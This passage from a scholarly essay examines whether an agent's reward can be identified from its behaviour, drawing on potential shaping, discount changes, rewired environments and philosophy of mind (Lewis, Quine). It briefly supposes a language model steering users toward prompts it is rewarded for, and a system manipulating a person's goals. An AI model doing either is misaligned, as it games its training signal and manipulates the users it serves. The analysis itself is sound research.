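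Her algorithm could show whether she wants the money or Bob. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she seems to want Bob. But this test works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" stands for the probability of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this as the old problem of how symbols get their meaning, which also arose for the symbols A and B in the two-room agent's program.

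The assumptions also affect what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertising system persuades someone to buy a product. On one account, she is still rational and now wants the product. On another, her goals are unchanged and the advertisement has overridden them. Both accounts predict the same purchase, but the system has harmed her only on the second. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a system that assigns even a small probability to the first account may have a reason to manipulate her, if it can give her goals that are very easy to satisfy.

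### Perverse beliefs and desires

Lewis saw that beliefs and desires could offset each other even for a perfectly rational person. Suppose Karla posts a parcel to a friend abroad and will never hear whether it arrived. Here are two accounts of what she believes will happen if she posts it, and of how much she wants it:

| Result of posting the parcel | Ordinary probability | Ordinary value | Perverse probability | Perverse value |
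|---|---|---|---|---|
| It delights her friend | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −10 |
| It upsets her friend | 0.1 | −10 | 0.9 | 10 |

The expected value of posting the parcel is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on both accounts, so if not posting it is worth 0, both predict that she will post it. On the perverse account, she wants to upset her friend and is fairly sure that she will.

Lewis's general method starts with the probability and value that a person assigns to every possible world, or complete way things might be. It groups together the worlds in which she has the same evidence and behaves in the same way. Within each group, we can reassign the probabilities and values among the worlds, as long as each probability stays paired with its value. The group's total probability and average value stay the same, so every action remains as good as it was, whatever evidence she receives. We could therefore interpret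 her as expecting terrible things to happen wherever she isn't looking, and as wanting them to happen.

Lewis did not think that people's attitudes are so indeterminate. He held that the correct interpretation must also be charitable, meaning that it gives people beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived their life. Charity includes a preference for natural contents. For example, we should say that someone wants a long life, not that she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

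Naturalness alone cannot rule out the perverse account of the parcel. Upsetting a friend is about as natural a thing to want as delighting one, so only the demand for reasonable attitudes counts against that account. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make a similar point about Jeffrey's theory, where the rival probabilities for snow in London need not differ in naturalness. They also doubt that an interpreter could use charity to choose between those probabilities, because the interpreter would first have to know what Karla believed before she received any evidence and how she understood that evidence.

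Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* defends Lewis and counts claims about theorems of this kind among the common misunderstandings of his theory. On Elliott's reading, beliefs and desires are whatever states play the roles that ordinary psychology gives them. These roles connect them to sensory evidence as well as to behaviour. The roles require only modest rationality, so Karla can have beliefs without satisfying Savage's axioms.

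This theory also gives a reason to reject the reversed planner. If one state normally causes more coffee-seeking than another, then, other things being equal, we describe it by assigning a higher utility to having coffee. A state that makes someone seek coffee whenever she can is therefore a desire for coffee, and it makes no sense to add that she may hate it. Lewis thus treats the link between desiring something and seeking it as part of what "desire" means, while Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as an assumption the observer has to bring. If Lewis is right, it can be a fact that Karla wants to please her friend, even though her behaviour fits the perverse account equally well.

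Williams describes a harder case in Imperfect Cognitions' *The Nature of Representation* (2015), where a person is interpreted as thinking that the universe is empty except for her "bubble", the surroundings that she can perceive and affect. He calls this the bubble puzzle in *Representational scepticism* (2016). Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain that such a person gives very little credence to events outside the bubble and does not care about them. For instance, we could say that Karla posts the parcel because she wants to have dropped it into a postbox, and that she has no view about any recipient.

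An empty universe is not an especially unnatural thing to believe in, so naturalness may not exclude the bubble. Williams later proposed that the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person most responsive to reasons. Someone who has received letters from abroad has good reason to believe that there are people there and to care about them. Hattiangadi objects that this still leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined. The proposal explains what is wrong with the bubble only if there are already facts about what people have reason to believe and want.

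### Whether rival accounts of a mind differ only in notation

Nobody seems to have compared these cases with both proxy functions and reward shaping, so this comparison is an inference. The exchanges between belief, desire and rationality are closer to Quine's construction than reward shaping is, because each exchange involves two changes that cancel. Lewis's exchange of worlds is the closest, because it rearranges worlds one-to-one and carries probability and value along with them, just as a proxy function rearranges objects and carries names and predicates along.

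However, a proxy function leaves "Karla thinks her friend will like the parcel" true, whatever "Karla" and "parcel" now refer to, whereas the perverse account makes the sentence false. In this respect, the exchanges resemble Quine's indeterminacy of translation, which the permutation theorem does not support.

The notation view is therefore harder to defend here. According to Elliott, Lewis compared the contents of beliefs and desires to the numbers we use for temperatures. By the test from measurement theory, "Karla thinks an offer is more likely than not" is an artefact, because it is true on one assignment that fits her preferences about the job and false on another. Someone who thinks that only preferences are real could accept this, but beliefs can be right or wrong. If Karla knows that the firm makes an offer to exactly half of its applicants, and knows nothing else that bears on her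 chances, a probability of 0.5 is reasonable and 0.75 is a mistake, whereas a correct temperature reading stays correct when it is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The reversed planner is the best case for the notation view. Engineers often describe a machine as minimising costs, and nobody thinks this differs from maximising rewards equal to minus the costs. Each description pairs a planner with a reward, and the two pairs are equivalent. Problems arise only if someone combines the reward from one pair with the planner from the other, which is like reading 32 off a Fahrenheit thermometer and treating it as Celsius.

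The planner that ignores rewards is different, because we cannot convert it back. It produces the same behaviour with every reward, so we cannot tell from the planner and reward which steps, if any, are mistakes. We can convert the two accounts of the parcel into each other, but they differ on what Karla wants to happen to her friend. Anyone choosing the next parcel for her needs to know which account is right.

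## Whether equivalent rewards stay equivalent when circumstances change

Suppose an observer knows an agent's beliefs and planner, and has narrowed its reward down to a reward class. On the notation view, any reward function in the class will do, and that is true for predicting what the agent does next in the same environment. But people often infer rewards to use them somewhere else. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, quote the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policies, so a record of past decisions is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tax on financial transactions. To predict its effects, we need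 to know how investors value trading, not just how they traded before the tax.

### Changing the discount

The shaped rewards in the two-room example are 0 for staying in Left, 6 for moving to Right, −4 for staying in Right and −10 for moving back. At a discount of 0.5, it is best to go to Right and stay there under both the original and the shaped reward. Now suppose the agent is more patient and has a discount of 0.9. If it takes each action once and then follows the best policy for that reward, the actions are worth:

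| Room | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | stay | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Left | move | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 6 + 0.9 × (−10) = −3 |
| Right | stay | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | −4 + 0.9 × (−10) = −13 |
| Right | move | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −10 + 0.9 × 0 = −10 |

The agent should still go to Right under the original reward, but under the shaped reward it should leave Right and stay in Left.

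With these potentials, shaping adds 5 to the agent's reward for each step that ends in Right and subtracts 10 from its reward on the next step. At a discount factor of 0.5, losing 10 one step later is equivalent to losing 5 now, so the two changes cancel. At 0.9, it is equivalent to losing 9 now, so shaping produces a net loss of 4 for each step that ends in Right. The agent therefore acts as if the reward for ending in Right were 1 − 4 = −3.

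In general, if we make a shaping term for the discount γ₁ and use it at γ₂, we can split it into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s').

The part in brackets is potential shaping for the new discount, so it is harmless. The rest is a bonus or penalty for ending up in s', and it can change the best policy. In the two-room example, it outweighs the original reward of 1 once the discount is above 0.6. If the potential of Right were 1,000 instead of 10, it would do so at any discount above 0.501.

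In the 2025 doctoral thesis, Skalse proves that this problem is general. Suppose that the evidence cannot reveal shaping at one discount, and that the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes. Then at any other discount, however close, some reward functions that fit the evidence equally well have different optimal policies. A reward class contains rewards that are, by the STARC measure, about as far apart at the new discount as any two rewards can be.

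These worst cases depend on potentials that are large compared with the original rewards. If the potentials of the two rooms differ by at most 10, every shaped version of the original reward has the same best policy at any discount between 0.4 and 0.6. Positive scaling doesn't change the best policy at any discount.

### Rewiring the buttons

Changing the environment has different effects. Suppose each room has two buttons, "stay" and "move", and a second reward gives 0 for pressing the usual button ("move" in Left and "stay" in Right) and −1 for pressing the other. The usual button always takes the agent to Right, so this reward is 1 lower than the original on every possible step. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order, and even a noisy agent would behave the same under both.

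Now someone swaps the wires behind the buttons in Left, so that "stay" takes the agent to Right and "move" leaves it in Left. Under the original reward, pressing "stay" in Left is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and pressing "move" is worth 1, so the agent should switch buttons. Under the button-pressing reward, it should keep pressing "move" and remain in Left forever, where it earns 0 of the original reward at every step. The two rewards always differed by more than a constant, but only on steps that could not happen before the rewiring.

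Potential shaping still preserves the optimal policies after the rewiring if rewards are assigned to the steps between rooms. Going from Left to Right then earns 6 whichever button the agent presses, so pressing "stay" in Left is worth 6 + 0.5 × (−8) = 2 and pressing "move" is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent should switch buttons, as it should under the original reward. The shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policies under any change in the transition probabilities, provided the discount stays the same.

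### How little one environment can guarantee

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result about rewards that people learn in one environment and use in another. Take any reward function R₁, any old and new transition probabilities, and any list of target numbers L(s, a), one for each state and action. Then there is a reward function R₂ such that:

- under the old probabilities, the average of R₂(s, a, s') equals the average of R₁(s, a, s') for every state and action;
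- under the new probabilities, the average of R₂(s, a, s') equals L(s, a) for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

The first condition means that R₂ differs from R₁ only by S'-redistribution, so nobody could distinguish them by observing behaviour in the old environment. The second means that R₂ can reward the agent for anything wherever the environment has changed.

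In the proof, the rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two linear equations for each affected state and action, one for each average. The equations could conflict only if one list of probabilities were a multiple of the other. Since both lists sum to 1, they would then be identical, but we have assumed that they differ.

Even a slight change in the environment can give previously equivalent rewards different optimal policies. Suppose moving from Left always worked in the old environment but fails 1 time in 100 in the new one. A reward of −599 for trying to move but remaining in Left made no difference in the old environment, because that never happened. In the new one, it lowers the average reward for trying to move to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−599) = −5, so the agent should stay in Left.

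Skalse gives an example in which both outcomes are common. An agent walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right takes it right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. Steps in other directions slip in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of the three rightward results and −1 for each of the three leftward ones. Another gives −1 for going straight right but 3 and 1 for the two rightward diagonals, so a step to the right still averages 1. It gives 1 for going straight left but −3 and −1 for the two leftward diagonals, so a step to the left still averages −1. When the floor dries and the agent stops slipping, going right earns more under the first reward function, and going left earns more under the second.

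The theorem depends on rewards that can vary with the next state, because a reward that depends only on the state and the action leaves nothing to redistribute. Skalse and Abate defend the more general form because it brings out ambiguities that earlier analyses missed. But rewards in the simpler form are not safe to transfer either. If we attach rewards to buttons, pressing "move" in Left earns 6 with the shaped numbers wherever it leads, and pressing the usual button earns 1 with the original numbers. After the rewiring in Left, the agent can press "move" there for ever under either reward. With the original numbers, an agent that starts in Right should stay, because staying is worth 2 and leaving is worth 1. With the shaped numbers, it should leave, because leaving is worth −10 + 0.5 × 12 = −4 and staying is worth −6. The two rewards now lead to different choices in Right, even though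 only Left was rewired, because the shaped numbers for Left depend on where its buttons used to lead.

### Stopping before the optimum

An agent that learns by trial and error may not reach the optimal policy, so we also need to know whether equivalent rewards have the same effect during training. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what each action is worth. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in s', it changes the estimate by a fraction α of the error:

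error = r + γ × (the best estimate for s') − Q(s, a).

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. The first receives shaped rewards, and the second receives the original rewards but starts with each estimate higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proves that the two learners update their estimates by the same amounts if they have the same experiences. The second learner's error is the reward plus γ times its estimate for the next state, minus its estimate for the current one, so its higher estimates add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the error. Shaping adds the same amount to the first learner's reward. Since the updates are equal, the estimates still differ by Φ(s) afterward, and the same argument applies to the next update.

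We can check this in the two rooms with α = 0.5. The first learner starts with estimates of 0. The second starts with 0 for both actions in Left and 10 for both actions in Right.

| Experience | Error with shaped rewards | Error with original rewards and raised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from Left to Right | 6 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 6 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 6 |
| Stays in Right | −4 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = −4 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −4 |

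After these two steps, the first learner's estimates in Right are −2 for staying and 0 for leaving, and the second learner's are 8 and 10. If they choose the action with the higher estimate, both will leave Right. Most learning methods choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, so the two learners still have the same probability of taking each action.

But a learner with the original rewards and initial estimates of 0 would now have estimates of 0.5 for staying in Right and 0 for leaving, so it would stay. If training stopped here, the original reward, but not the shaped one, would have produced the best policy. With enough further experience, both learners would find the best policy.

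*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that shaping and initial estimates have the same effects only under "unrealistically strict conditions", since the learners must have the same sequence of experiences. The condition is less strict than it sounds for learners like these, because any given sequence is as likely for one learner as for the other.

According to Wiewiora, an agent whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach a goal. If the environment is deterministic and the estimates are high enough, the time is only polynomial. A badly chosen potential can therefore slow learning, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

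Even an ideal potential may not help. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent on a 25 × 25 grid that used the optimal values as potentials, which should have made the task easy. When all its initial estimates were 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Initial estimates of 0.01 solved the problem.

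Larger systems show similar effects. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. They compared three rewards:

- a baseline for matching the commanded speed while moving smoothly and efficiently;
- the baseline plus direct bonuses for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs;
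- the baseline plus the same three bonuses in the form of potentials.

Jeon and colleagues trained the robot ten times with each reward, for 1,000 rounds per run, and compared the results using only the baseline reward. With potentials, the robot got slightly better results and reached them slightly sooner. The clearer benefit was consistency. The variance between runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct bonuses and 2.025 with the baseline alone. The results with potentials also changed much less when they varied the bonuses from a tenth to ten times their usual size.

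With the baseline alone, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, and its runs often ended early when it had to turn. Adding potentials corrected the gait, although in theory they should not change the optimal policy. This is probably because training on the baseline never reached the optimum.

This was not an exact test of the theorem. Jeon and colleagues used a discount of 1 in the shaping term because training was less stable with discounted potentials, but the robot's discount was 0.99. By the formula above, this mismatch adds a direct bonus of (1 − 0.99)Φ(s'), or 1% of the next state's potential, at each step. The bonus is small compared with the direct bonuses in the second reward, but it could still change which gait is best.

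### Watching an agent in several settings

Since equivalent rewards can come apart in new circumstances, an observer can use those circumstances to find out which reward an agent has. Amin and Singh show how much an experimenter could learn with complete control over the transition probabilities. They assume that the reward depends only on the state in which the agent arrives, and that the agent acts optimally in every environment. The experimenter proceeds in two stages:

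1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which state has the higher reward. A knockout tournament finds the best state, and a similar one finds the worst.
2. In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that takes it permanently to the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until it is almost indifferent.

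If four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, an agent in the second state is indifferent when the gamble has a one-third chance of leading to the best state. Its reward is therefore a third of the way from the lowest to the highest. Each experiment can include many states, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough. Only the scale and a constant shift remain unknown, unless the agent is indifferent to everything.

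Real experimenters have less control, but they may be able to build walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route to square x. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller one at square y. Amin and Singh describe further mazes in which the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows that y has a reward and limits how large it can be. They also simulated agents on a 10 × 10 grid, where one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. With only one maze, even the best estimate was off by more than 5 somewhere on the grid. They report that choosing several mazes for what each would reveal is an effective way to identify the rewards.

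Cao and colleagues study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for random choices. They assume that the observer knows the size of this bonus and that rewards depend only on the state and action. With one environment and one discount, the agent's policy determines the reward except for one free number per state. Economists had already established this in 2002, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent under a second discount, or in a sufficiently different second environment, can leave only a single constant undetermined.

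The two rooms show how a second discount helps. Suppose the noisy agent chooses the right action with probability 0.731 in both rooms, at discounts of both 0.5 and 0.9. Let v be the value of each room at 0.5 and w its value at 0.9, including the bonus. Cao and colleagues show that the reward for a step must be

ln(probability of the action) + v(s) − 0.5v(s'),

and the same formula must give the same reward with w and 0.9. The probabilities are the same at both discounts, so for every step

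v(s) − 0.5v(s') = w(s) − 0.9w(s').

For a step that stays in the same room, this gives 0.5v = 0.1w, so w is 5 times v in each room. For the step from Left to Right, it then gives

v(Left) − 0.5v(Right) = 5v(Left) − 4.5v(Right),

so v(Left) = v(Right). The rewards are therefore ln 0.731 = −0.313 for the right action and ln 0.269 = −1.313 for the wrong one, plus a constant. Adding 1.313 gives the original 1 and 0. An agent with the shaped reward would have behaved very differently at 0.9, where it would move from Left with a probability of only 0.047.

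A known deadline can also provide the evidence. At the last step, only the immediate reward matters if nothing further depends on where the agent ends up. In that case, an agent in Left moves with probability 0.731 under the original reward and 0.998 under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues prove that one environment and one discount can provide enough evidence if the reward is the same at every step, the observer knows what the final states are worth, and the agent's possible routes are varied enough. Two steps are enough in the two-room example.

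### The assumptions behind these results

A second environment at the same discount is as informative as a second discount only if we assume that rewards ignore the next state. Suppose a noisy agent's true reward is 1 for each step that ends in Right, and we observe the agent before and after the buttons in Left are rewired. Up to a constant, only one reward based on states and actions fits both sets of observations. It gives 2 for each step that starts in Right and 0 for each that starts in Left, which is the true reward after shaping with a potential of −2 for Right.

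We would then be confident of the wrong reward, and further rewiring would not correct us, because shaping leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged in every environment. Observing the agent at a second discount would correct us. At a discount of 0.9, it would choose the right action with probability 0.858 if it earned 2 for starting in Right, but 0.731 if it earned 1 for ending there. Rolland and colleagues observe that the condition under which a second discount identifies the reward is also the condition under which one agent is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can therefore replace a second discount, but the agent's reward may not have that form.

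Rolland and colleagues also give an exact test for whether two settings are different enough. A matrix containing both sets of transition probabilities and both discounts must have a rank of one less than twice the number of states, which a computer can easily check. The rank is one less because a constant always remains unknown. Cao and colleagues warn that, in practice, two settings may pass such a test and still be so similar that small errors in the data lead to large errors in the reward.

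We cannot identify some rewards from behavior, however many agents we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends only on its own previous value. An agent might get 5 extra reward on every sunny day, but this would never affect its behavior, because it cannot change the weather. We would need to give it some control over the weather to detect the extra reward.

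We can sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two observed agents yields an optimal policy in a third environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof from 2022 that environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee this kind of transfer. For agents whose internal models are uncertain, Bellot and colleagues similarly ask which actions the agents might take instead of trying to find the one correct model.

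Demonstrations are often hard to collect, so the choice of environments matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers methods for choosing from a fixed set of environments, which is more realistic than the complete control that Amin and Singh first assumed. The methods are meant to find a reward that will work under new transition probabilities, and they come with guarantees about how many demonstrations they need.

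The problem takes a different form in language models. *Learning from Failures* claims provable gains in identifiability, but comparing answers to the same prompt cannot reveal a number that the reward model adds to all of them, however the comparisons are chosen. This number is harmless if the language model answers one prompt at a time. But if answers to requests for poems score 102 and 101, answers to other requests score 2 and 1, and developers use these scores to train a model over whole conversations, the model can earn more by steering users towards asking for poems. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result.

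All these methods also assume that the agent finds a new optimal policy when its circumstances change. An agent that consists only of the rule "in Left, press 'move'; in Right, press 'stay'" will keep pressing "move" after the rewiring. An observer who assumes that it acts optimally will conclude that it wants to press that button, when it may not have adapted. Retraining the agent would not resolve this ambiguity, because its behaviour would then reflect whatever reward the trainer used.

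### Whether new circumstances could expose a proxy function

For an agent that does adapt, we can sort the differences between rewards by what would reveal them:

| Difference between two rewards | What could reveal it in an optimal agent |
|---|---|
| Positive scaling | nothing the agent does |
| A constant shift | letting the agent affect when the episode ends |
| Potential shaping | a different discount or a known deadline |
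| S'-redistribution, or rewards for impossible steps | different transition probabilities |
| The size of the penalties for wrong actions | different transition probabilities |
| Rewards for events beyond the agent's control | giving the agent some control over them |

Every row except the first describes a difference that can affect behaviour in some circumstances. If the agent has a definite disposition to act in those circumstances, there is a fact of the matter about the difference even before anyone tests it, and the present evidence just doesn't settle which reward the agent has. Scaling is the clearest case of a difference only in notation. Shaping is harder to classify, because changing the environment alone can't reveal it. If an agent's discount never changes and its task never ends, we may never get the evidence that a second discount would provide.

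None of the sources compares these tests with Quine's proxy functions, so what follows is an inference. Shaping fails at a new discount because the discount changes and the added term does not. Quine's construction has nothing that corresponds to the discount. As we saw, the predicate "is the proxy of something foggy" is true of London's proxy exactly when London is foggy, and that proxy can be the set whose only member is London, which exists whenever London does.

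We could similarly protect shaping by letting the added term depend on the agent's current discount. At a discount of 0.9, the four shaped rewards would be 0, 10, 0 and −10, and the best policy would again be to go to Right and stay there. This resembles Putnam's scheme, in which "cat" refers to different things in different circumstances. An observer could reject such a reward on the grounds that what an agent wants should not vary with its patience. An interpreter could likewise insist that "cat" apply to the same kind of thing in all circumstances, which would rule out Putnam's scheme but not a proxy function that stays the same throughout.

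The interpreter needs evidence other than how the truth values of sentences vary to rule out a fixed proxy function. Reynolds looked for it in the inferences people draw, and causal theorists look for it in the history of words. In each case, the interpreter first has to argue that this evidence bears on what words refer to. By contrast, an observer who wants to distinguish the original reward from the shaped one only has to watch the agent at a different discount factor.
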